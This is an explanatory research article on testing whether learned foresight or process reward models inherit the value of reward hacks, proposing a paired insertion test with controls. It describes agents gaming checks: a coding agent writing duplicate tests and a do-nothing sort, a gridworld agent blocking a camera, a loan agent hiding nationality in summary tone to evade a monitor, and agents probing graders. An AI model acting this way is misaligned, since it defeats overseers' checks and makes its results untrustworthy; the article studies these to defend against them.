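# Testing trained foresight models for inherited exploit value

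## What is a foresight model, and how can it pick up the value of a reward hack?

A foresight model is a trained model that predicts how much an agent's present action will help later, using only the information available when the agent acts. Developers can use that prediction as the agent's reward. The agent then gets credit for a useful early step when it takes it, even in a long task, and does not need to plan ahead because the prediction already accounts for the action's later effects.

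A foresight model can pick up the value of a reward hack from its training data, which consists of examples of actions and their outcomes. If some of those examples end in a high score that an earlier agent got by cheating, a model that fits its data well will rate the first step of the cheat highly. An agent that seeks high ratings from the model will learn to take that step, even if its own training never rewarded it for looking ahead.

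Few published experiments study foresight models directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, from preference reward models, which learn from human comparisons of answers, and from gridworlds, small boards where researchers can compute every value exactly.

### Reward, value and reward hacks

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, sometimes with distant rewards discounted. This value depends on the continuation policy, the behaviour assumed to follow. For example, a winning chess endgame has a higher value if a grandmaster plays it out than if a beginner does.

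Ordinary reinforcement learning looks, in state $s$, for the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $v$ its value. The value term carries credit backwards in time. A move that earns nothing now still looks attractive if it leads somewhere that pays.

A reward hack, or exploit, is behaviour that earns high measured reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step ones. A chatbot that gets a good rating by flattering its user's beliefs has committed a single-step hack. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps together to earn the high return. The early step is a setup action, which earns little by itself but makes a later exploit possible.

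A setup action can look innocent, as one of the paper's environments shows. In it, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, checking that an already sorted list stays as it is, and then submitting a function that returned its input unchanged. Each test was correct, but combining them with that function let the model pass without sorting anything.

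Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a 2015 toy model by Stuart Armstrong, makes the same structure easier to analyse. An agent moves on a board, usually four cells by four, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along that row at the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the measured reward pays 1 for every box, minus 0.01 for each step taken, over at most 50 steps. Only the camera enforces the limit, by ending the episode if a box drops into the hole in its view. A box in the bottom row blocks that view. The agent can therefore leave one box there, push the other into the hole unobserved, then push the blocking box in after it and be rewarded for both.

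Parking the box is the setup action. The agent loses 0.01 for it, as for any other move that does not score, and it is useful only for what it allows later. Since the step penalties total at most half a point, a second box more than makes up for the detour whenever the agent has time to reach it. Farquhar and colleagues also defined an ideal reward, hidden from the agent, that gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box.

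### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose to stop the backward flow of credit altogether. They call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. At each step the agent maximizes

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

and nothing else. Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward from the environment. The approval term $r^{A}$ is an estimate, made by an overseer, of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects; the overseer is the person or system that decides what reward the agent receives. In the neural-network experiments, the researchers cut each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes, added the approval to each step's reward and ran a standard training update. No later reward ever reached an earlier action.

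The paper supports this with a result about incentives: an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a hack for later, but it still has a reason to choose actions that score well with whatever produces the approval. If a foresight model produces it, the agent's behavior depends on which actions that model rates highly.

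When Farquhar and colleagues set approval to zero in Camera Dropbox, the agent could solve the task only with a longer planning horizon. For the main experiments, they computed approval from the value function of a policy that was optimal under the ideal reward, so the approval term did not favour blocking the camera. Using the team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, against 0% for MONA with this exact approval. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always hacked, and training with approval that did not favour the exploit eliminated the hacking.

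Outside a gridworld, nobody has the value function of an ideal policy. Human overseers can forecast how useful a step will be, but slowly, and only for plans they understand. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would struggle to reproduce Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder, because human overseers would not have approved it. It is therefore tempting to base approval on something more informative than a human forecast, and the obvious candidate is what actually happened after the step.

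### How much approval may depend on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, from pure prediction by the overseer to a full replay of events.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Consequence for reward hacks |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action helps with that | Among the safest options, and the most restrictive for the agent |
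| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without observing what the agent does next | The overseer has to see why the action helps |
| Delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may anticipate a hack's payoff and include it in the forecast |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or the real environment, and uses the reward obtained | Hacks that the overseer might complete unwittingly earn approval |
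| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning, except for hacks that rely on details missing from the simulator |
| Plays out the whole trajectory in the real environment and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that having the overseer predict how useful an action will be is the right choice in many cases. As a general rule, they say approval should not depend on directly observing an action's consequences, and they note that this excludes several popular methods for automatically generating step-by-step feedback.

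A trained foresight model is hard to place in this table. It resembles the delegated forecaster because it scores an action without observing any consequences. But if developers fitted it to recorded results, its parameters summarize the consequences of many earlier actions, and its scores reflect them. Whether the rule permits such a model depends on whether "consequences" means those of the action being evaluated or those of similar past actions. The second reading seems right for safety, and the paper's mathematics shows why.

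### What the theorems imply for a hackable reward

Take some environment with a reward $r^{I}$, which the paper calls the base reward, and let $\pi^{*}$ be a policy that is optimal for it. Now set the approval of an action equal to the expected value of the next state under that policy:

$$r^{A}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[v_{\pi^{*}}(s')].$$

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent with this approval is optimal for the base reward. This follows because the agent maximizes $r^{I}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[v_{\pi^{*}}(s')]$, which an optimal far-sighted agent also maximizes (the Bellman optimality condition). They present the theorem as an existence proof that short-sighted training with good enough approval need not reduce performance.

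The proof does not require the base reward to be a good one. If the base reward is Camera Dropbox's measured reward, the optimal policy blocks the camera wherever time allows, so the value of a state with the camera blocked includes the reward for the second box. The agent receives this value as approval when it blocks the camera with the first box. It therefore learns the complete hack, even though it looks only one step ahead and no future reward is passed back to it. The successful experiment differed only in that the researchers based the value function on the ideal reward.

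An optimal policy is an extreme case, and a companion theorem covers the ordinary one. Let $\pi$ be any expert policy, and let approval equal the expected value of the next state when $\pi$ carries on from there. The resulting MONA policy then satisfies

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_{\pi}(s)$$

in every state, so it earns at least as much base reward as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with imitation. A perfect imitator improves on the expert by zero steps, while MONA improves by one, since it picks the best current action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards.

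Suppose the base reward is hackable, that after a setup action the expert completes the exploit with probability $p$, and that completing it adds $B$ to the return. The approval for the setup action then includes a term $pB$ that does not come from useful work, which is the action's inherited exploit value. If the expert never completes the exploit, $p$ is zero and so is this term. The agent will prefer the setup action once $pB$ exceeds what the action otherwise loses relative to the best honest alternative. When that loss is small and $B$ is large, a small $p$ is enough, so the agent can regularly choose a hack that the expert completes only occasionally.

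### The frozen-policy experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval directly in an environment called Loan Applications, with a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model as the agent. The agent reads a synthetic loan application and writes a summary of the relevant factors. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A second language model monitors the summary and subtracts reward for any hint of the applicant's nationality.

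The researchers constructed the data so that an agent could earn more by using nationality. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of these labels at random, and then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore always predicts the label, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns -1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

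Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent beat that ceiling, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to put the nationality into the tone of the summary. When an application listed a woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as Welsh, the agent described her debt-to-income position as very favourable. When the researchers changed only that word to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. To test how much the reward depended on nationality, they changed the nationality in each application, kept everything else the same, including the correct answer, and measured how far the reward fell. The reward fell steeply for the ordinary agent and hardly at all for a MONA agent whose approval came from the language-model rater.

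They then kept the myopic training and changed the source of approval. After each summary, a frozen policy (one that no longer learns) made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hack came back, even though the agent could not coordinate with its future self when a separate policy made the decision. The agent learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of the summary, the frozen policy responded to that sentiment, and the nationality test showed that the applicant's origin was again driving decisions.

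The frozen policy had not been trained to cheat, but it completed the exploit because it read gloomy summaries as grounds for rejection, as any reader might. In a further analysis, the researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model and found that the agent had first learned a hack that also worked on the frozen model. Later in training, the agent developed a version that depended on its own ability to decode the summary. The first hack needed little coordination between steps, so it was close to a single-step hack. The frozen-policy result is therefore good evidence that outcome-based approval rewards exploits that a fixed continuation policy will complete, but weaker evidence about hacks that need several deliberate moves in a row.

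It is also a two-step environment, built so that the forbidden information was decisive, and its approval came from live rollouts (completions of the task from a given point) instead of a trained predictor. Farquhar and colleagues do discuss predictors, using the same example. If the overseer bases approval on a prediction market on expected reward, traders may notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer sees only the price, approves the summary and rewards the hack without understanding it.

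### From replayed outcomes to a fitted model

A foresight model fitted to recorded outcomes is in much the same position as those traders. Call the measured, hackable reward behind its training examples the training reward. For each recorded action, developers add up the training reward that followed and train the model to predict the sum, $G$. If they minimize squared error, the best possible prediction is the conditional average

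$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid s,a],$$

which is the value of the action when the policies that generated the data carry on from it. With enough data and a flexible enough model, fitting thus reproduces the approval function of the companion theorem, with the data-generating policies in the role of the expert. Any exploit that those policies completed contributes its $pB$. No step in the procedure is a mistake from a statistical point of view, and a more accurate model inherits the exploit more faithfully.

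Real models differ from this ideal in ways that could help or hurt. A model with little data on a rare exploit may miss it entirely. It may also generalize and give high scores to actions that only resemble a known setup action. Freezing the dataset offers limited protection, because the model can then learn only from exploits that earlier agents found. Developers lose that protection if they keep refitting the model to the current agent's results. The setup is then close to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a learned value function commonly does the same job.

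### Process reward models as the nearest real example

The most studied foresight models are a type of process reward model, a model that scores each step of a solution, usually to a mathematics problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to judge whether each step is correct, but notes that other work uses the term for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching a right answer, and only these are foresight models.

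Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for training on eventual success in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so they needed no human graders. A language model called the completer wrote eight continuations from each step of a partial solution, and the researchers compared the final answers with the known one. Soft labelling gives the step the fraction of continuations that succeed. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of three successes out of five, for a label of 0.6. Hard labelling gives the step a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes these as the two common strategies.

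Wang and colleagues then used the model's scores as a reward after every reasoning step. The accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. Their training algorithm was not myopic, but the reward was still a foresight model's output. Farquhar and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd* as one example of what approval must not be.

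The scores depend on the completer, which is the continuation policy here. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a model trained this way estimates only the completer's chance of success from a step, which can differ a good deal from whether the step is correct. The completer may be too weak to succeed after a correct step, or may recover from a wrong one by luck. Some designs score progress instead. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes one, due to Setlur and colleagues, that adds a bonus for how much a step improves a reference policy's chance of success. This is close to MONA's notion of approval, but the scores still come from completed rollouts.

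Hard labels are especially suspect where the success signal can be hacked, because they give an action full marks if even one continuation succeeds. Suppose each continuation finds an exploit with probability 0.1. Soft labelling then adds about 0.1 to the average score of the setup action. Hard labelling with eight continuations gives the setup action full marks whenever at least one of them finds the exploit, which has a probability of $1-0.9^{8}$, or about 57%. Yet Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that this lenient rule gave the best results of the thresholds they tried.

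Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, state that training a process reward model on rollouts brings in the principles of a value model. Their experiments show how this affects the model's handling of flawed steps that still lead to a correct answer. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by rollouts and once by asking a large language model to check each step, then trained a process reward model on each set of labels. The rollout-trained model was slightly better at picking a solution with a correct final answer from eight candidates (65.9% against 65.3%). It was clearly worse at locating the first faulty step, with an average F1 score of 40.1 against 46.5. A model trained on about 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5.

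The gap was widest on solutions with a wrong step and a right answer. A model trained on the open *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, while the same base model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. The datasets also differ in ways other than the source of their labels, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the labelling method. Still, a wrong step that leads to reward is a harmless analogue of a setup action, and the rollout-trained model nearly always missed it.

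The resemblance is limited because the grader in these mathematics datasets compares a final answer with a known one, and the agent has no camera to block. A wrong step gets credit because the completer recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck, without anything corrupting the measurement. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues therefore show process reward models giving bad steps credit for good outcomes, but they do not show a model learning that tampering is rewarded.

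## What exactly should a test measure?

A test should measure a quantity that grows with the exploit payoffs in a foresight model's training outcomes and responds as little as possible to anything else. A high score for a setup action does not show that the model has learned the value of an exploit, because the agent may already have been in a strong position, the action may also help with honest work, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake.

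### A formula for inherited exploit value

Take a state $s$ and a setup action $a$. Testers compare $a$ with a control action $c$, a harmless action of similar length, style and position. For each action they need two numbers. The first, $V$, is the foresight model's prediction. The second, $A$, is the audited value: the average result after the action, as scored by a slower, more careful check that the exploit should not fool. The inherited exploit value is

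$$[V(s,a)-V(s,c)]-[A(s,a)-A(s,c)].$$

The first bracket is the premium the model assigns to the setup action over the control. The second is the premium the action should get, provided the audit is correct.

Testers subtract the control's score because an action's score depends heavily on how promising the situation already was. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, illustrate this with process reward models that predict eventual success in mathematics. In their example, a search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions retains a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the first step starts from a stronger position. When they used such scores as rewards, with a very capable model completing the solutions, the trained policies only rephrased the question, which scored well because the capable model could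 succeed from there anyway.

Setlur and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the value of the state before the step, and they call the result progress. That baseline is the same for $a$ and $c$, so it cancels in the first bracket. The formula therefore works for models that predict either values or progress.

The audited bracket allows for setup actions that have honest uses. For example, the programming agent repeated one sorting test ten times, but a single copy belongs in any reasonable set of tests, so a foresight model should give some credit for writing it. If the model rates that action 0.3 above a neutral control and the audit supports 0.2 of that difference, the inherited value is 0.1.

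Rearranging the terms gives

$$[V(s,a)-A(s,a)]-[V(s,c)-A(s,c)],$$

which is the model's overestimate of the setup action minus its overestimate of the control. A model that is too optimistic about both actions by the same amount gets a result of zero.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) relies on a similar cancellation. Its method, tested in gridworlds and on simulated robots, decides whether an agent should learn from a new experience. It forecasts training with and without the experience and scores the two resulting policies with the same learned estimator of future reward. If the estimator is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can lower true return by at most $2\epsilon$. Opryshko et al. expect the real margin to be smaller, because the estimator's errors on the two policies are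 correlated and largely cancel. Comparing a setup action with a control action cancels the model's errors only to the extent that the two actions share whatever causes them.

### Camera Dropbox in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the audit uses the same amounts as the measured reward, 1 per box minus 0.01 per step, but stops counting at the first box. The agent can block the camera with its next move or make a harmless detour.

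Suppose also that the agents in the training data always completed the exploit once they had blocked the camera. From there, they took 15 steps to push in both boxes, the first after six. After the detour, they pushed in one box in six steps, and the camera then ended the episode.

| | Blocking the camera | Harmless detour |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight model's prediction, $V$ | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
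| Audited value, $A$ | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
| Overestimate, $V-A$ | 0.91 | 0 |

The inherited exploit value is $(1.85-0.94)-(0.94-0.94)=0.91$. It consists of one point for the second box, less 0.09 for the nine extra steps.

Suppose a greedy agent, which looks only one step ahead, receives the prediction as approval. Either move carries an immediate penalty of 0.01, so blocking the camera earns 1.84 and the detour earns 0.93, and the agent blocks the camera. With the audited values as approval, it would have been indifferent between the two moves.

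The measured inherited value depends on the audit. The ideal reward that Farquhar and colleagues defined subtracts a point for the second box. An audit that used this reward and followed the trajectory to the end would value blocking the camera at $1-1-0.15=-0.15$. The inherited value would then be 2.00, although the model and the agent's behavior had not changed. Testers therefore have to use the same audit when comparing two foresight models. They should also report the model's premium by itself, since the agent responds to that premium.

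### Dependence on the continuation policy

The prediction of 1.85 assumes that blocking the camera always leads to the complete exploit. Suppose instead that the agents in the training data completed the exploit with probability $p$ and otherwise finished as they did after the detour. The prediction is then $0.94+0.91p$ and the inherited value is $0.91p$, so the greedy agent blocks the camera even at $p=0.1$.

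At $p=0$ the premium disappears, although the reward is as hackable as before. Under the game's actual rules, the premium could even turn negative. With the camera blocked, the first box does not end the episode, so an agent that ignores the second box loses 0.01 per step until the 50-step limit. If blocking was its first move, its return from there is $1-0.49=0.51$, and the inherited value is $-0.43$. The model would have learned only that these particular agents gained nothing by tampering, but a tester might conclude that it had learned to disapprove of tampering.

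*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a small example of how a poor continuation policy can make the best option look worse than the alternative. An agent first chooses between two branches, with no immediate reward. It can then earn 1 or 0 on the first branch, and 2/3 or 1/2 on the second. The continuation policy always takes the worse option, so under this policy the first branch is worth 0 and the second 1/2. An agent rewarded with these values takes the second branch and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1. If the payoff of 1 came from an exploit, a model fitted to this policy would score the setup action, choosing the first branch, below the alternative, though the paper's example does not itself involve reward hacking.

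The same paper shows that an agent does reach the best branch if it maximizes the sum of progress scores from the same poor policy, because the scores along a trajectory add up to the trajectory's total reward minus a constant. An inherited value of zero is therefore reassuring only about agents that look one step ahead. An agent trained on the sum of a model's progress scores may still find an exploit to which the model assigns no premium.

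A continuation policy that is too capable can also hide the difference between two steps, because it nearly always succeeds after either one. Setlur and colleagues consider a policy that makes $K$ attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this policy succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. If a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time after one step and 40% after another, making four attempts widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.28, but making 32 shrinks it to less than 0.001. In their search experiments with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts gave the most useful scores.

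An expert hacker would have the same effect on a test for inherited value. After the harmless detour, it would go back and block the camera. If that took two steps, the model would predict 1.83 for the detour, and the audited value would be 0.92. The formula gives $(1.85-1.83)-(0.94-0.92)=0$, even though both predictions include 0.91 from the exploit. Testers can catch this by reporting the overestimate for each action as well as the difference, or avoid it by choosing a control action that makes the exploit impossible afterward.

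Agents also become better at exploiting their own setup actions during training, as the ordinary agent did in Loan Applications. Given the same summaries, a frozen decision-maker earned most of the agent's reward at first, but only about half of it towards the end of training. Values based on the frozen decision-maker would therefore have increasingly understated what the summaries were worth to the agent that wrote them.

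Testers should therefore report which continuation policy they used, and use the same one for the prediction and the audit. If skilled agents produced the model's training outcomes but less skilled agents complete the audited trajectories, the formula's result will include the difference in skill wherever that difference affects outcomes after the setup action more than outcomes after the control. Repeating the test with a second policy, closer to the agent developers intend to train, would show how much the result depends on the choice of policy.

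### Representing, predicting and rewarding an exploit

A foresight model represents an exploit if its activations contain information that distinguishes trajectories with the exploit from trajectories without it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a tampered camera as its motivating example. A prediction model may represent the tampering even though the camera footage it predicts looks good. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that a probe may find information that is left over from earlier processing and never used by the model.

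A model's internal activations can contain information that its output barely reflects. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in agent decision models, which choose an agent's next action and are not foresight models. The paper tested them on cases where an action had failed but the agent's own record claimed success. On phone tasks, the models' outputs barely distinguished these cases from real successes, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Probes on the same models' activations reached 0.74 to 0.79. Most of the evidence of failure was available inside the models but had little influence on their decisions.

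A model can predict that an exploit would be rewarded if it forecasts the right training reward for a trajectory that completes the exploit. To test this, developers have to fix the continuation or show the model a later state. In Camera Dropbox, they could present a board on which one box has already dropped unseen and the other is next to the hole, then check whether the model predicts nearly one more point. A model may pass this test and still fail to credit the move that blocked the camera many steps earlier.

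Developers can also subtract predicted hacking from the reward. Heath did this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments lasted about a million, and Heath warns that the signal may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The result is therefore weak evidence that subtracting the predicted hack prevented hacking.

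Some process reward models already have separate outputs that would allow this kind of design. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes DuaShepherd, which has one output for whether the steps so far are correct and another for the chance of eventual success. DuaShepherd combines the two, but in principle developers could inspect the predicted chance of success without rewarding the agent for it.

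The model's score rewards an exploit if the agent receives a higher number for the setup action than for the control, by more than the audit justifies. The formula compares the numbers the agent receives, and only those numbers directly train it. A model can reward an exploit without representing cheating in any recognizable way. In a small gridworld, for example, a foresight model can be a table with one number for each state. The table contains nothing about cameras, but an entry of 1.85 for the board with the blocked camera still trains an agent to use the hack.

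Conversely, a score can contain full information about an exploit without rewarding it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a two-option classifier that always scores the first option 0 and scores the second −2 or −1 depending on the correct answer. It always chooses the first option, but the correct answer can be recovered exactly from the second score. A foresight model might similarly score every setup action slightly lower than its control. A probe could then identify the exploit perfectly from the score, while a greedy agent would learn to avoid it.

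A successful probe also does not show which features affect the score. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in a language model by removing different sets of internal features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing a random set changed 1%. To show that a representation of an exploit contributes to a foresight model's score, researchers would have to remove it in the same way and measure the change in the score.

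### Premiums that do not come from exploits

Ordinary prediction error can make a setup action look valuable to a model that never saw an exploit succeed. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to approval based on a policy that did not hack. With very heavy noise, MONA prevented less hacking than it did with no approval at all. The extra hacking could not have been inherited, because the approval did not include any exploit payoff. Random errors vary between pairs of actions, so testers can reduce their effect by averaging over many pairs. An inherited premium should remain after averaging, and it should be larger for exploits that paid more or succeeded more often in the training data.

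A systematic bias toward certain kinds of text does not average out. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for preference reward models. If the negative texts in a dataset happen to contain more typos, comparing average scores can show a large effect of sentiment, even for a model whose scores do not depend on sentiment. A foresight model that scores fluent text higher could appear to assign value to an exploit if the setup actions were better written than the controls. The audit would not correct for this, because fluency does not change the audited outcome.

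Asking a language model to rewrite one action into the other does not guarantee a fair control. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos when they asked it to change only the sentiment of a text. They therefore had each text rewritten twice, first to change the sentiment and then to change it back, and compared the two rewrites. GPT-4o had usually corrected the typos in both, so the effect of the corrections on the score tended to cancel.

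Developers can find out where a premium comes from by fitting a second foresight model to the same trajectories, using audited outcomes instead of the training reward. If the premium disappears, it came from exploit payoffs. Otherwise, it has another cause, such as the model's response to style.

The closest published comparison changes the training data in a different way. In one gridworld used by Opryshko and colleagues, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5. Their method prevented hacking in every run after 300 steps of pretraining in a version without the spurious reward, but did no better than the ordinary learner without pretraining. This is consistent with the idea that an estimator's training data determine whether it assigns high value to a hack, but the estimator combined a value function with a learned reward model, so the experiment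 does not isolate the value function's effect. They also acknowledge that their method would not prevent an exploit to which the estimator had already learned to assign high value.

Pretraining the reward model on data without hacks did not remove every weakness. In a variant without the check on new experiences, they froze the model after pretraining and trained policies on its predictions. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The policy had exploited an error in the reward model that filtering the training data could not have prevented, since the data contained no exploits.

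## Does inserting a known setup action raise the predicted value?

Inserting a known setup action should raise the predicted value if the foresight model learned from trajectories in which that action led to a rewarded exploit. Testers can add the action to one copy of an honest trajectory and a harmless control action to another, then compare the model's scores. They can do this without access to the model's internals and without training a policy, so they can run the test before anyone uses the model as a reward.

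No 2026 study appears to have inserted a real exploit setup and measured whether a value model or critic then predicts a higher value. In the closest experiments, researchers changed the text scored by process or preference reward models, deleted actions from trajectories given to a hack detector, or screened experiences before adding them to a value function's training data. These experiments show how much scores can change for reasons unrelated to exploits, and therefore which controls the test needs.

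### The procedure

Testers start by listing exploits that work against the training reward, with the setup action for each. Recorded hacks are a good source. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line tasks in which language-model agents had cheated the automatic checker. They deleted one action at a time from each trajectory and measured how far a small hack detector's score moved. In trajectories with hacks, actions in the first fifth accounted for about 54% of the total movement. Agents typically inspected the checker before exploiting it. Those inspections are candidate setup actions, but a change in the detector's score when an action is deleted does not prove that the exploit depended on that action.

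The host trajectories should be honest runs in which the exploit was available but the agent did not use it. Testers cut each host at a point where the setup action would make sense and no payoff is visible yet. They append the setup action to one copy and the control action to an otherwise identical copy, then have the model score the added action in each. In Camera Dropbox, the setup action could be a push that moves a box into the camera's line of sight, and the control could be a push that leaves the view clear.

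For each pair, testers subtract the control's score from the setup action's score. The average of these differences is the premium in the formula for inherited exploit value. It needs a fairly narrow confidence interval, because even a small premium can change which action a greedy agent chooses. Suppose the agents in the training data completed a one-point exploit 5% of the time, which gives a premium of 0.05. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 independent pairs give a 95% interval of about ±0.04, and 400 pairs give about ±0.02.

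Pairs that share an exploit are not independent, so 400 wordings of one setup action cannot replace a varied list of exploits. Testers can account for this by resampling whole exploits when they compute the confidence interval. They should also report each exploit separately, since an average over thirty exploits could hide a large increase in predicted value for one of them.

Finally, testers repeat the test at several distances from the payoff. They can insert the setup action earlier in the task, or let the agent continue after the insertion and score a later step. Suppose 5% of the agents that blocked the camera went on to score twice, but 80% of those that had also pushed one box in unseen did so. The expected payoff from the second box is then 16 times larger at the later point, and a test may detect it only there. Discounting can also make distant payoffs harder to detect. If developers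 discounted future rewards by 5% per step, a payoff 40 steps away would count for about 13% of its size.

### Controls that show where a jump comes from

A higher score for the setup action could have several causes, and each control rules out one of them. The simplest control inserts a neutral filler step, which changes nothing in the environment, to measure how the model responds to any added step.

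Testers should also insert the setup action in an environment where they have closed the exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses this idea to label finished answers, counting a response as a hack if it earns reward with the loophole open but fails with it closed. Opryshko and colleagues built closed versions of their gridworlds to collect training data without hacks. In one gridworld, a switch changes the measured reward for rocks from −1 to +10. The closed version has no switch, so it has no setup action to insert. An insertion test should instead keep the switch but disconnect it.

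The model's input has to show that the exploit is closed. If developers patch a grader and nothing in the trajectory reveals the patch, the model will give the setup action the same score in the patched and unpatched environments, whatever it has learned.

The payoff step alone is another useful control. Since a multi-step hack needs both steps, testers can score four versions of a trajectory: neither step, only the setup, only the payoff step, and both. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming environment, the payoff step is the function that returns its input unchanged. It passes if the tests are ten copies of the sorted-list test but fails if they are varied. If the function raises the predicted value in both cases, the model is responding to what the exploit looks like and ignoring whether it will work.

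Finally, testers can run the same pairs through a clean model, a foresight model trained without exploit outcomes. They should subtract its premium, which may be nonzero, from the tested model's premium. Opryshko and colleagues trained agents on a frozen, hack-free reward model, and in five of seven tasks these agents matched an agent trained on the true reward. In another task, where crossing a forbidden cell reduces reward only if a supervisor is present, they hacked anyway. The hack-free data for that task came from a version in which the supervisor was always present.

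It also helps to train a contaminated model by adding a known exploit to its data at a known rate. Testers can then calculate roughly what premium that model should show. If the test doesn't detect this premium, a null result on the real model is weak evidence that it hasn't inherited exploit value.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The setup action raises the score, while filler, the closed exploit and the clean model show no jump | Strong evidence of inherited exploit value |
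| Filler raises the score about as much | The model favours added steps, so the jump is no evidence about the exploit |
| The jump is just as large with the exploit visibly closed | The model credits the action itself, because of its honest uses, its wording or a habit learned from exploit outcomes; the clean model should lack only the learned habit |
| The clean model shows the same jump | Exploit outcomes did not cause it, but an agent trained on the score could still learn the setup action |
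| The payoff step raises the score and the setup action does not | The model recognizes the end of the exploit, or its appearance, without passing credit back to the start |
| Nothing raises the score, even setup and payoff together | The model has not learned this exploit's value, or the test cannot detect it; the contaminated model helps to tell which |

### How far scores move when there is no exploit

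The largest experiment of this general kind tested process reward models on changes that should not affect their scores. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, took 1,000 mathematics problems and had a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters write five solutions to each. They gave half of the solutions a plausible error in the middle, such as a flipped sign, that led to a wrong answer. They then changed the solutions in three ways:

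- They inserted steps that only restate earlier work, beginning with phrases such as "Let me restate what we have so far".
- They reordered steps, moving a step only if nothing it depended on came later.
- They added confident phrases, such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

Three annotators checked 500 of the changed solutions without knowing the type of change or the models' scores. The reasoning was still valid in 96.4% of the solutions with restatements, 98.9% of those with confident phrases and 88.7% of the reordered ones. After the researchers removed invalid changes and unreadable outputs, 4,687 solutions remained. Inserting an action may also break the reasoning, since reordering did so in about one case in nine even though the software tracked which steps depended on which.

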